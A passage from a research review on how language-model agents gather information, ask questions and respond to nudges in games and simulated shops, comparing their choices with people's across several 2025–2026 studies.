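EIG = h(0.1 + 0.8p) − h(0.1)

Here h(x) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability x. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that comes only from the spotter's mistakes. An even split now yields at most 0.53 bits instead of 1, and a split of 2 to 14 yields 0.25 instead of 0.54.

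The researchers also built a method that helps a model at inference time:

1. A program draws a large sample of boards that fit the shots so far and gives each one a weight for how well it fits the answers.
2. The language model proposes several questions and translates each into a short program, which returns yes or no for every sampled board.
3. The weighted share of boards that return yes gives p, and the captain asks the question with the highest expected information gain.
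4. After the reply, the program multiplies the weight of each board that agrees with it by 0.9 and the weight of each board that disagrees by 0.1.
5. The captain's best shot is the square that contains a ship in the largest weighted share of boards.
6. Before each turn, the program estimates how likely the best shot would be to hit after one more question. The captain asks the question only if 95% of that figure is higher than the chance of a hit now.

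The last step uses a rough version of the value of information, rating each question by how much it should improve the next shot. The score in the table below, which runs from 0 to 1, is the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit and the share of ship squares found.

| Captain | Bits per question | Questions per game | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 8.2 | 0.615 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.242 | 14.9 | 0.367 |
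| Llama 4 Scout, better questions only | 0.469 | 14.8 | 0.393 |
| Llama 4 Scout, full method | 0.490 | 15.0 | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.1 | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o, better questions only | 0.476 | 14.3 | 0.471 |
| GPT-4o, full method | 0.513 | 15.0 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 8.0 | 0.716 |

Choosing better questions raised Llama 4 Scout's information gain by 0.227 bits per question, the largest improvement of the three models, but hardly changed its score. The model had better answers but still fired at poor squares. Its score rose sharply only when the program also chose the shots. With the full method, it beat the human players in about 82% of comparisons on the same boards, at roughly 1% of GPT-5's running cost. GPT-5 gained little from the extra help, which may mean it already reasons in a similar way.

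People also got less out of the answers they received than they could have. A program that asks no questions and always fires at the square most likely to be a hit scored 0.614, the same as people who asked eight questions a game. Pairs who asked more questions still tended to score higher. The questions may have helped them make up for imprecise reasoning about the board, but more engaged players may also have both asked more questions and aimed better.

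Grand and colleagues repeated the test with models playing Guess Who?, in which the player has eight yes/no questions to identify one of 100 characters. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, and Llama 4 Scout's from 30% to 72%. No people played this version, so the results support the claim that the method improves performance but can't show whether it makes models more like people. In both games, a program can list or sample the possibilities, but nobody can list every state that a shop might be in. The researchers suggest that models may have to learn to generate such possibilities themselves.

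### Information that an agent does not act on

Llama 4 Scout's poor shots after good answers are one example of an agent failing to use what it has found out. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure this failure directly. Their belief-action gap is the expected value that an agent gives up by not taking the best action under its own beliefs:

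gap = maxₐ E[ value of a ] − E[ value of the action taken ]

Both averages weight each situation the agent might be in by how likely the agent thinks it is. Suppose an agent is 90% sure there is a wall to its left. Moving left is worth 5 points if the way is clear and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 0.5 points on average. If moving up is worth 3 points and the agent moves left, the gap is 2.5 points.

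The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, with the whole map provided as text at every step. They trained small classifiers (probes) to read the model's position and progress from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much it valued each position. Over 3,194 moves, the average gap between the model's actions and its estimated beliefs was 0.467 when it had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. After reasoning, the probes identified the model's exact position 13% of the time, down from 35%. Reasoning therefore seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its estimated beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

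These figures depend on estimates of what the agent values, and those estimates are poor. In a maze with four possible directions, they predicted only 29% of new moves without reasoning and 45% with it. The method also infers the agent's values from its moves, then uses those values to count some of the same moves as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about values and mistakes applies here too, so some of the measured gap may come from wrong estimates of the agent's values.

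More direct evidence comes from asking the model questions. In three cases, it correctly reported a wall in one direction but chose to move that way. The researchers present these cases as illustrations, which don't show how common the problem is. The model also answered the questions in separate runs from the ones in which it moved.

In another test, the model's written reasoning strongly affected what it did. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 70%, the model switched every time. When that probability was at least 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only about 10%. A shop can't write in an agent's private reasoning, but this result may mean that suggestions do the most harm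 when an agent copies them into its reasoning without checking them.

### When an agent should question its user

Users often know things an agent can't find by searching, such as whether they want an electric kettle or one for the hob. An agent that never asks may buy the wrong kettle, but one that asks about everything saves the user no time. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose that the agent should ask only while the value of a question outweighs the time and attention it takes from the user. This is the one-step rule for opening cells in the basket game, applied to questions.

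Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the user wants an electric kettle. The right type is worth £30 to the user and the wrong one nothing, so buying now is worth £24 on average. Asking first raises this to £30. The £6 gain is far more than the 50p of the user's attention that a question takes, so the agent should ask. Suppose also that the agent has no idea whether the user prefers black or white, but the right colour is worth only 40p extra. Asking about colour gains 20p on average, which is less than 50p, so the agent should choose a colour itself. The colour question gives the agent more information than the type question (1 bit against 0.72) but is worth less to the user.

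In Dong and colleagues' method, the language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want. For each possible question, it predicts the user's answers, updates its probabilities for each answer and calculates the best result it could then expect. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and acts when no question is worth that burden. A common alternative is to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold, such as 90%. This doesn't account for the stakes, so an agent would need the same confidence to guess an animal as to diagnose a disease.

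The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping with details removed from the user's request. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives separately for each condition. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of animal guessing, worth 1 point, and diagnosis, worth 10.

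| Cost of each question | Score with the value-of-information rule | Score with the best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best alternative was never to ask. An agent that estimated the value of its questions correctly would have done at least as well on average, so Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help. The rule depends on the models' probabilities, and Dong and colleagues found these less reliable for diagnoses, which were worth the most points.

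The researchers also set the penalty for asking a question without measuring how much questions bother people. That burden could differ a great deal between someone browsing on a sofa and someone in a meeting. An agent would have to estimate it from behaviour, but a user who ignores a question may be busy or may not care about the answer.

### Where better search and human-like search part ways

Better search makes an agent more human-like only where people search better than it does. In the button task, people sample almost perfectly, so a model that learned to sample better would become more like them. But it may need to reason worse to match their conclusions. At high effort, GPT-5 Mini would have to lose about 4.6 more games in every 100 through faulty inference to be as inaccurate as people.

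In Battleship, GPT-5 asks about as many questions as people do, but its questions are more informative. The full method raises Llama 4 Scout's score above people's but makes its behavior less like theirs, since the model asks all 15 questions while people ask about half. Questions do not count as shots, so a player who can ask them without effort should use them all. People had to think of each question, type it and wait for a partner, so stopping at about eight may have been a sensible use of their effort.

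Averages also hide differences in how people search. Grand and colleagues found that some captains alternated between questions and shots, while others asked most of their questions before firing. An agent that asks eight questions in every game matches the human average but not this variety, and classifiers that distinguish people from agents by how they make decisions can detect such patterns.

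These results support one part of Cherep and colleagues' conclusion, because players with nearly the same success rate searched and reasoned differently. They complicate another part, that developers should test whether agents respond to the value of information, because people respond to it imperfectly. An agent that searches better than people could pass that test but fail a test of whether it searches like them.

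## Shopping experiments and market data: agents in realistic settings

Someone buying a kettle online has to judge how far to trust the price, the rating and the seller's description, which a player in the basket game does not. Researchers have put agents into simulated shops to see whether they are as easy to steer there as in the basket game. Others have looked for signs that listings on the marketplace Etsy have changed since language models began to read them.

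### Changing one sentence on a product page

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, software that fetches the web pages an agent requests and edits their text before passing them on. ABxLab can work with ordinary websites, but the experiments used a simulated shop.

The agent starts with two product pages open in separate tabs and an instruction to put the best product in the cart. It can click, scroll, type and switch tabs, and it reads the text on screen but sees no pictures. The trial ends when it adds a product to the cart or has taken ten actions. Both products are in the same category, their ratings are within ten points of each other on a 100-point scale, and the more expensive one costs at most 50% more.

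ABxLab then inserts one of ten sentences below a product's title. Some claim expert approval, for example that the product is the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. Others claim that it sells well or will soon be unavailable, offer free shipping or a free second item, or warn that the buyer cannot return it. For each sentence, the researchers ran 50 product pairs without the sentence, with it on the first page and with it on the second, which makes 1,500 trials per model. They tested 17 models, none newer than GPT-5, in more than 80,000 trials including follow-ups.

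This design can show what causes a choice. In a real shop, the "best seller" badge tends to go to products that people already like, so an agent that buys one may be responding to the badge or to whatever made the product popular. In ABxLab, the researchers decide which product gets the sentence, and each product gets it as often as its rival. The brand and description stay the same in all three versions, so they can't explain a change in the agent's choice.

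The researchers edited prices in the same way but did not edit ratings. To remove rating differences, they selected new pairs of products with the same rating. A higher-rated product may also have a better description, so the evidence that ratings themselves cause choices is weaker.

### Ratings first, then price, then the added sentence

The table gives effects in percentage points. The analysis compares the two products within each trial, so an effect of 50 points means that the favoured product in an otherwise even pair is chosen about 75% of the time and the other 25%.

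| Player | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 9.9 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
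| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Cherep and colleagues suggest that many agents decide by a ranked list of cues. The agent mostly takes the higher-rated product, or the cheaper one if the ratings are equal. If the prices are equal too, it follows the added sentence. When the researchers edited the pages so that both products had the same price, the agents no longer preferred the one that had been cheaper, so they had been responding to the price itself and not to some other feature of cheap products.

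The size of a difference mattered much less than its direction. In a follow-up with wider gaps, even doubling a product's price only modestly increased the chance that an agent chose the cheaper one. A person might pay 50p more for a better-rated kettle but not £20 more, while an agent that follows a ranked list of criteria would make the same choice in both cases.

GPT-4.1 Nano ignored all of these cues and chose the product it viewed first about 95% of the time. When ratings were equal, most of the other models tended to choose the product they viewed second.

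### How people compared

For comparison with the agents, 30 people each made 50 choices between the same products. Only the added sentences had a statistically significant effect on their choices. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured, but their results support this much better for ratings than for the added sentences. Sixteen of the 17 models responded to ratings more strongly than people did. The added sentences had a smaller effect on nine models, including o3, o4 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, than on people (9.9 points), and a larger effect on the other eight.

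The nudge effects of around 50 points come from trials in which the products had equal ratings and prices, and the researchers did not run those trials with people. If two kettles had the same price and rating, many people might also choose the one that Wirecutter recommends.

The human averages may also hide strong preferences that cancel out. If half the participants look for a bargain and half distrust cheap goods, the average effect of a low price is near zero even though everyone cares about price.

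Some of the ten sentences are not nudges, since a nudge should leave the options unchanged. Free shipping lowers what the buyer pays, and a ban on returns makes a purchase riskier, so an agent is right to consider them. The offer of a free second item is less clear. With ratings and prices equal, it had an effect of 58 points on consumables such as cookies and 49 points on durable goods such as cameras. A second camera has some value, but probably not much to a user who asked for one.

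The agents' responses also depended on what the prompt said about the user. The researchers gave six of the models a one-sentence description of the user. When it said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the effect of the expert sentences nearly disappeared and sometimes reversed. When it said that the user valued such recommendations highly, the agents followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. A developer can therefore protect an agent from one kind of nudge by adding a line to the prompt, but the agent may follow that line too rigidly. For example, an agent told that the user is on a tight budget might choose the cheapest kettle even if the user would pay 20p more for one with a far better rating.

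ABxLab also recorded each agent's actions. Agents generally looked at both products, and most then decided quickly instead of scrolling for more information. The study has no matching record for people, so it can show that they choose differently from agents but not whether they also search differently.

### Defaults and satisfaction badges in a grocery shop

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* describes a second randomised experiment, which tested newer models in a simulated shop. The shop sold two products in each of six grocery categories, including tomatoes and pasta. The experiment used 3,600 agents running on six models, and each agent chose one product from each category for a meal with friends.

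A third of the agents saw a neutral page, a third saw one product of each kind preselected, and a third saw one marked as having the highest customer satisfaction. Half of the nudged agents saw the nudge on one set of products and half on the other, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the nudged product 50% of the time on average. Half of the agents ran with reasoning off and half with it set to high.

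The experiment tests an idea from dual-process theory, which divides human thinking into fast, automatic processes and slow, reflective ones. A default is supposed to work through automatic thinking, because accepting it takes no thought, and a satisfaction badge through reflection, because it influences only someone who considers what it means. If switching on an agent's reasoning resembles a move from automatic to reflective thinking, it should weaken the effect of defaults and strengthen the effect of badges.

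Across all six models combined, agents with reasoning chose the preselected product less often and the product with the badge slightly more often (98%, against 96% without reasoning), as predicted. The figures for individual models look different.

| Model | Default, no reasoning | Default, high reasoning | Badge, no reasoning | Badge, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% | 99.7% | 98.8% |
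| GPT-5.4 Mini | 89% | 88% | 91% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% | 83% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | nearly 100% |

Reasoning reliably weakened the default's effect in GPT-5.4 and the two Gemini models, and reliably strengthened the badge's effect in GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. No model showed both changes, and in GPT-5.4 the badge's effect became slightly weaker. The pattern the theory predicts appears only in the average across models. However, some models followed the badge so often without reasoning that its effect had no room to grow.

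Turning reasoning on or off is also an unreliable proxy for the two kinds of thinking. The researchers checked this by asking the models to count letters in words, some of them invented. Reasoning raised overall accuracy from 80% to 99%, but both Claude models were always right without it because they usually spelled out the words in their visible answers. They still did some step-by-step work with reasoning off, which may explain why turning it on changed their shopping so little.

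A simpler explanation, which needs no automatic or reflective system, fits the averages equally well. A satisfaction badge gives some evidence that a product is good, while a preselected box gives little, and reasoning may just help a model distinguish evidence from layout. Researchers could separate the two explanations with a badge that the page describes as random and a default that the page says an independent tester chose. If the dual-process account is right, reasoning should still strengthen the badge's effect and weaken the default's. If reasoning helps models weigh evidence, it should weaken the badge's effect and strengthen the default's.

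The basket game provides a little evidence for the dual-process account. Its defaults followed a stated rule that made them worth accepting in most games, yet GPT-5 accepted them less often as it reasoned more. However, a player who has opened several cells also needs a default less.

The researchers adapted the shop from a 2021 experiment with people. They state that the agents responded more strongly than those participants did, but they give no figures for the human participants. The results also don't show that the agents chose badly, because a satisfaction badge is a sensible reason to pick one packet of pasta over another when the only other information is a picture and a short description. Relying on the badge would be a problem in a shop where sellers could buy it.

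### Measuring a listing's hold on a model in bits

In both experiments, the researchers wrote the persuasive text themselves. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for changes that sellers had already made. They define a mecha-nudge as a change in how options are presented that systematically influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for people. A seller may create one unintentionally by copying a successful competitor. Etsy is a natural place to look because ChatGPT sends it many visitors and lets users buy some Etsy products within the chat.

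Frey and Ethayarajh asked how well a listing's text predicts what an agent will do with it. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5 Mini, standing in for a shopping agent, reads a listing's title and description and answers "select" or "pass". Its instructions tell it to select only exceptional items.
2. The researchers draw equal numbers of selected and passed listings, so that someone who hasn't read a listing can only guess.
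3. They train a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the decision from the text, and train a second copy to predict it without any text. They do this separately for listings from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.
4. They test both copies on listings that neither has seen.

Each test listing receives a score in bits:

score = log₂ P(decision, given the text) − log₂ P(decision, without the text)

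Suppose the agent selects a handmade kettle. Without the listing's text, the model gives "select" a probability of 0.5. If the text raises that probability to 0.9, the score is log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the text lowers it to 0.25, the score is −1. The highest possible score here is 1, when the text raises the probability to 1.

The score measures how predictable a choice is, whether it is a purchase or a rejection. Words such as "junk" raised the score partly by making rejections easier to predict, so a higher average doesn't mean that agents buy more from Etsy.

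The average score rose from 0.645 bits for listings from before ChatGPT to 0.788 for later ones. This rise of 0.143 bits is about 40% of the largest possible rise, 0.355. The geometric mean of the probability the model assigned to the agent's actual decision rose from about 78% to 86%. The full dataset holds just over six million listings, but the main comparison uses the roughly 20,000 test listings that remained after sampling and balancing.

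### What else could explain the rise on Etsy

Frey and Ethayarajh tested several other explanations for the rise. Official drug labels, which sellers can't freely rewrite, showed almost no rise (0.003 bits), which suggests that the cause wasn't a general drift in language over the years. Having GPT-5 Mini rewrite old listings added only 0.018 bits, which suggests that AI-written prose wasn't the cause either. The rise was 0.117 bits after they accounted for price, reviews, ratings and discounts, and it persisted when they used other models to make or predict the decisions.

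They acknowledge that the data can't establish a cause, and the way the listings were collected leaves room for other explanations. The collection was made in November 2025, so the listings dated 2020 are those that sellers had kept online for five years. They may differ, in ways unrelated to agents, from the listings that disappeared.

The mix of goods may also have changed. Balancing cut 500,000 older listings to about 154,000 and 500,000 newer ones to about 45,000. If balancing kept every listing in the smaller group, presumably the selected ones, GPT-5 Mini selected about 15% of the older listings and under 5% of the newer ones. A few exceptional items among many ordinary ones could be easier to spot, even if no seller wrote for a machine. The rise was still 0.117 bits when Gemma, a Google model whose decisions were less lopsided, made the selections, which makes this explanation less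 likely but doesn't rule it out.

The timing is mixed evidence that agents caused the change. Scores were flat before ChatGPT, rose by 0.11 bits in the first half of 2023, fell back to half that gain a year later, and reached a gain of 0.12 bits by the first half of 2025. The second rise fits the October 2024 launch of ChatGPT's search feature, which could read live listings. The first is harder to attribute to agents, because ChatGPT could then recommend products only from old training data, which did not include new listings.

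To test whether newer listings were also more informative to people, the researchers asked participants how likely another person would be to guess their choice from the listing. By this measure, newer listings gave people 0.015 bits less information than older ones, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that the listings became more informative to models but not to people. However, the model scores come from predictions on thousands of listings and the human scores from people's own estimates, so the difference in method may explain part of the gap.

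Frey and Ethayarajh also compared the scores with the number of reviews each product had received, as a rough guide to sales. Among newer listings that the agent would select, a score one bit higher was associated with 82% more reviews, or 15.5% more after they accounted for the seller and the listing's age. It is unclear from the reviews whether a person or an agent chose the product, and a successful seller may write clearer listings for other reasons.

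### What control and realism each buy

The basket game has a best choice, so researchers can tell when a nudge leads to a mistake. In a shop, nobody knows which of two kettles a given user would be happier with, so ABxLab can show that a sentence caused a choice but not that the choice was wrong. Unlike the game, neither shopping experiment records people's searches.

The simulated shops show how agents weigh competing cues, as they must on a real page. The basket game has no customer ratings, so it could not have revealed how heavily agents depend on them. Because of this dependence, a seller can attract an agent more reliably with a slightly better rating than with a persuasive sentence. ABxLab also shows that a nudge's strength depends on what else is on the page. The effect of an added sentence on GPT-5 rose from 22 to 53 points when the same pairs of products had equal prices. Laboratory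 estimates of susceptibility to nudges therefore can't be applied directly to a shop.

Unlike a fixed test page, the Etsy data allow for the possibility that sellers respond to agents. If they do, an agent that matched people's choices on last year's pages may not match them on this year's, even if the agent has not changed. But the data contain no purchases by agents, only one model's judgments of listings.

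A shop with both human and agent customers could combine these advantages. It could place a badge at random on one of two similar kettles, show the same pages to both groups, and log which pages each visitor opened, what they bought and what they returned. The returns would give at least a rough indication of which choices users regretted.

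## Prompting experiments: showing agents how people decided

A developer who wants a shopping agent to choose more like its user can add records of the user's past purchases to the prompt. This needs no training, and the same model can serve a thrifty user in one session and an impatient one in the next. Researchers have tried it in the basket game and in two business games. Others gave models no records, only a written account of the task and of how people reason about it. These experiments bear directly on the half of Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that concerns human data at inference time.

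### What a record can convey

Suppose a prompt contains 12 records of people buying kettles, each listing the pages a shopper opened and the kettle they bought. An agent can most easily learn the format, meaning which steps are possible and roughly how long a purchase takes. An agent that has never seen anyone untick a preselected warranty may not try it. The agent can also match how often people made a choice. If nine of the 12 shoppers took the preselected kettle, it can do so about three times in four. The shoppers' strategy is harder to learn because the agent has to infer a rule from their choices, such as checking the guarantee on a cheap kettle and the reviews on an expensive one.

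An agent that has picked up only the format or the frequencies can still look quite human on a familiar page, but only the strategy helps when the seller rearranges the page. An experimenter can find out which of these an agent is using by altering the records and checking whether its behaviour changes.

| Records in the prompt | Format | Frequencies | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games as people played them | kept | kept | kept |
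| Final choices swapped between games | kept | kept | lost |
| Some games repeated, so that acceptances become more common | kept | changed | kept |
| Records from an unrelated task | lost | lost | lost |

If an agent gets as close to people with swapped choices as with real ones, it was not using the strategy. If repeating the acceptances makes the agent accept more often, it is copying frequencies.

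A short prompt conveys frequencies poorly. People ended up with the default basket in 88% of the basket games that offered one. A prompt with six of these games drawn at random would show the default basket in all six 46% of the time (0.88⁶). An agent that saw six such outcomes could not tell whether people usually or always take the default.

### Twelve human games in the basket-game prompt

In their 2025 preprint, Cherep and colleagues gave agents prompts that each contained 12 example games played by people. They drew the games at random from people and tables not used in the test. Six of the games had no nudge. In the default experiment, the player accepted the default in three of the other six and declined it in three. In the suggestion experiment, three of the other six had an early suggestion and three had a late one. The team ran only six models with the examples, because GPT-3.5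 Turbo's context window was too small and they lacked the resources to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The table gives the KS distance between people and some of these models for the number of cells opened in games without a nudge. Each range covers several models that the preprint groups together.

| Experiment | Model | Instructions only | With 12 human games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaults | GPT-4o | 0.71–0.76 | 0.16–0.34 |
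| Defaults | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.16–0.34 |
| Defaults | o3 Mini | 0.37 | 0.16–0.34 |
| Defaults | GPT-4o Mini | 0.71–0.76 | 0.44–0.61 |
| Suggestions | GPT-4o Mini | 0.98 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Suggestions | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.19 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Suggestions | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.34–0.58 |
| Highlighting | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.98 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Highlighting | GPT-4o Mini | 0.89 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Highlighting | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.36–0.50 |

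The examples helped the models that had been furthest from people. GPT-4o improved most, and in the suggestion experiment its distance fell to 0.12, which was not significantly different from people. But in some experiments Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku had started close to people, and the examples moved them away. Perhaps the examples pulled every model towards similar habits, which would help a model that opens whole rows and harm one that already searches about as much as people do.

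This pattern helps reconcile the preprint with the 2026 article. The preprint concludes that human examples "can induce greater alignment", which fits the results for GPT-4o in the default experiment. In the article, Cherep and colleagues judge that the examples had little effect on how many cells models opened, though they reduced some extremes. Averaged over models and experiments, the gains and losses partly cancel. The article also covers more models, including some whose searches the examples had less room to improve.

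The team chose only games in which the player had opened at least one cell. Suppose people open nothing in 20% of games (an invented figure). A model that perfectly copied the number of reveals in the examples would always open something, so its KS distance from people would be 0.2. The filter probably helps with models that pick a basket without opening any cells, but it also removes the games that show when looking is not worth the price. When the prizes are equal in value, for example, a careful player accepts the default and opens nothing, a decision that none of the 12 examples could show.

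It is also hard to see how one game could contain both an accepted default and a reveal, since players accept the default before opening anything and then move on to the next table. The accepted examples may come from people who declined the default, searched, and then chose the same basket anyway.

### Why the nudges kept working

The examples did little to reduce the models' sensitivity to nudges. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted the default 100% of the time, which appears to be an average over all three prompt styles. If so, they accepted every default even when the prompt showed half of the players declining, and matched neither that proportion nor the true human rate.

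Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, never accepted a default at the start of a game unless its prompt contained examples of human games, though it sometimes chose the same basket later. The examples may have taught it about the format of the game, by showing that accepting was a normal move.

The human games could not have taught the models much about judging defaults in any case. Cherep and colleagues found that people accepted the default at the start about equally often whether or not it was the best basket. An agent that copied this perfectly would accept fewer defaults, but it would reject the best baskets about as often as the others. A developer who wants an agent to respond to the value of information therefore needs examples of good play, and human records contain only some.

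These results come from one prompting setup. The team notes that testing every number, order and mixture of examples is infeasible, and 12 games drawn from different people mix several strategies. Twelve games from one careful player, including some with no search, might work better.

### Whether the content of the records matters

The basket-game experiment has no condition with scrambled examples, so it cannot show whether models used people's strategies or only the surface features of their games. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, using programming problems and tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science. They put a model's earlier attempts and their scores into the prompt and let it try again. They then altered the scores or the attempts to find out which mattered.

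Adding earlier attempts improved the results, but by almost as much when the researchers removed the scores, replaced them with random ones, or reversed them so that the worst attempts appeared to be the best. In a follow-up on programming problems, the researchers gave six models the same five attempts with different scores. In 147 of the 360 model-problem pairs, the model did better with the attempts than without them. True scores beat both random and reversed scores in only 14 of those 147. A tie counted against the true scores, so 14 probably understates their influence somewhat.

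The researchers also changed the attempts themselves, using a single model, Qwen-3.5-9B. Higher numbers are better in both columns.

| Attempts in the prompt | Programming (share of tests passed) | ScienceWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
| The model's history from an earlier run | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| That history with its middle steps shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
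| That history with pieces of other tasks mixed in | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random actions or random code | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Shuffling the steps did not hurt performance, even in ScienceWorld, where the order of actions should matter. Kwon and colleagues conclude that models rely more on an attempt's surface form and its relevance to the task than on its logic. The programming results support the claim about relevance well, since attempts at a different problem halved the score. In ScienceWorld, however, attempts at a different task worked about as well as the model's own history. The researchers explain that ScienceWorld tasks share many actions, so even attempts at the wrong task provide useful vocabulary.

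They also measured how much a model copies what it has seen. Without any attempts in the prompt, 16% of the model's programs happened to match one of ten stored attempts, compared with 34% when the prompt included the attempts. Showing the model its worst attempt made each token of that attempt about 1.5 times as likely on average. Attaching the attempt's true score reduced that likelihood by a factor of about 1.06, and replacing the true score with a reversed one raised it by a factor of about 1.12. Telling the model to try something different hardly reduced the copying. Position mattered much more than scores. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised the rate at which the model reproduced it from 3% to 13%.

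Human demonstrations can include moves that a model would never make, whereas the model's own attempts mostly contain what it would have done anyway. The content of human demonstrations may therefore matter more. The experiments also measured success rather than resemblance to people, and none of the models was very large. Kwon and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that large models learn from examples differently.

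Even so, the results are a reason to be careful about putting shopping histories in a prompt. If models respond to records as they did here, including a kettle that the user regretted buying may make the agent more likely to buy it, even with a note about the regret. The order of the records could also change the agent's choices, so an experimenter should vary the order before attributing an effect to the content. In the basket game, prompting GPT-4o with human games whose reveals had been shuffled would show whether its KS distance fell because the original games showed people's strategies.

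### Continuing one person's record

Examples from 12 strangers give an agent no single strategy to follow. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, instead asked each agent to continue from where one person had stopped. They tested agents first with the instructions alone, then with an added sentence telling them to seek or avoid risk, and finally with a participant's record in the prompt. Each agent playing without a record had the age, gender, race and field of study of a real participant. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40 agents per model.

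In the main task, the player sells an item to simulated buyers in 60 auctions. Before each one, the player sees how many buyers there are (1, 4, 7 or 10) and sets a reserve price, the lowest price they will accept, from 0 to 100. The buyer with the highest limit wins and pays the second-highest limit or the reserve price, whichever is greater. If no buyer's limit reaches the reserve price, the player earns nothing.

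| Player, without guidance | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

The models and people earned nearly equal profits, but the models' prices varied much less. Giving the models the participants' demographic details did not produce a human range of behaviour. Telling the models to seek risk raised their prices, while telling them to avoid it changed little, which suggests that they were already cautious.

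Feng and colleagues describe the models as converging on rational, profit-maximising behaviour. The auction results don't fully support this. In the version that the published instructions describe, buyers' limits average 25 and most are very low. With one buyer, the average profit from a reserve price r is

r × ( 1 − (r / 100)^(1/3) )

A seller's average earnings are highest at a price of about 42, whatever the number of buyers. With a single buyer, a price of 42 earns 10.5 on average, while a price of 2, GPT-4o's average, earns about 1.5. The models raised their prices when there were four buyers and then settled between 20 and 26, well below the best price, while people kept raising theirs to nearly 40. The models were steadier than people but not clearly better at pricing. They probably earned a little more because some people set extreme prices and lost sales.

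In the imitation test, the researchers gave agents the first 30 rounds of one person's game and asked them to play the other 30. They then measured the KS distance between each agent's prices and the prices that person actually set in those rounds. The average distance was 0.62 for agents given no record and 0.31 for agents told to replicate the person's strategy. Other agents received the record as background and were told to maximise profit, with or without an explanation of auction theory. They averaged 0.40, which was not significantly different from 0.31. The record affected the agents even when they were not told to copy it.

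The agents' prices also became more varied, though still less varied than people's. The researchers measured variety as entropy. About three-quarters of people scored above 2 bits, while agents without a record rarely exceeded 1.2. Direct imitation roughly doubled the agents' entropy, but no agent came near the most varied people, who scored above 4 bits.

The second task, the newsvendor problem, gave similar results. A player orders newspapers before learning the day's demand, which is equally likely to be any number up to 300. The best order is 300 × (price − cost) / price, so a player who buys papers at $4 and sells them at $10 should order 180. Unaided models ordered close to the best quantity in nearly every round, while people's orders varied widely. Agents told to copy a person came closest to human behaviour, while agents free to pursue profit stayed nearer to the best order.

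The design leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the human records. An unaided agent set one price at a time and saw each result, while an imitating agent wrote all of its remaining prices in a single list without seeing any results. Writing 30 numbers in a row may itself make a model vary them more, and no condition tested this by asking for a list without a human record. Writing the list in advance also stops an agent from imitating how a person reacts to a lost sale, which is part of that person's strategy.

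### How close an agent can get to one person

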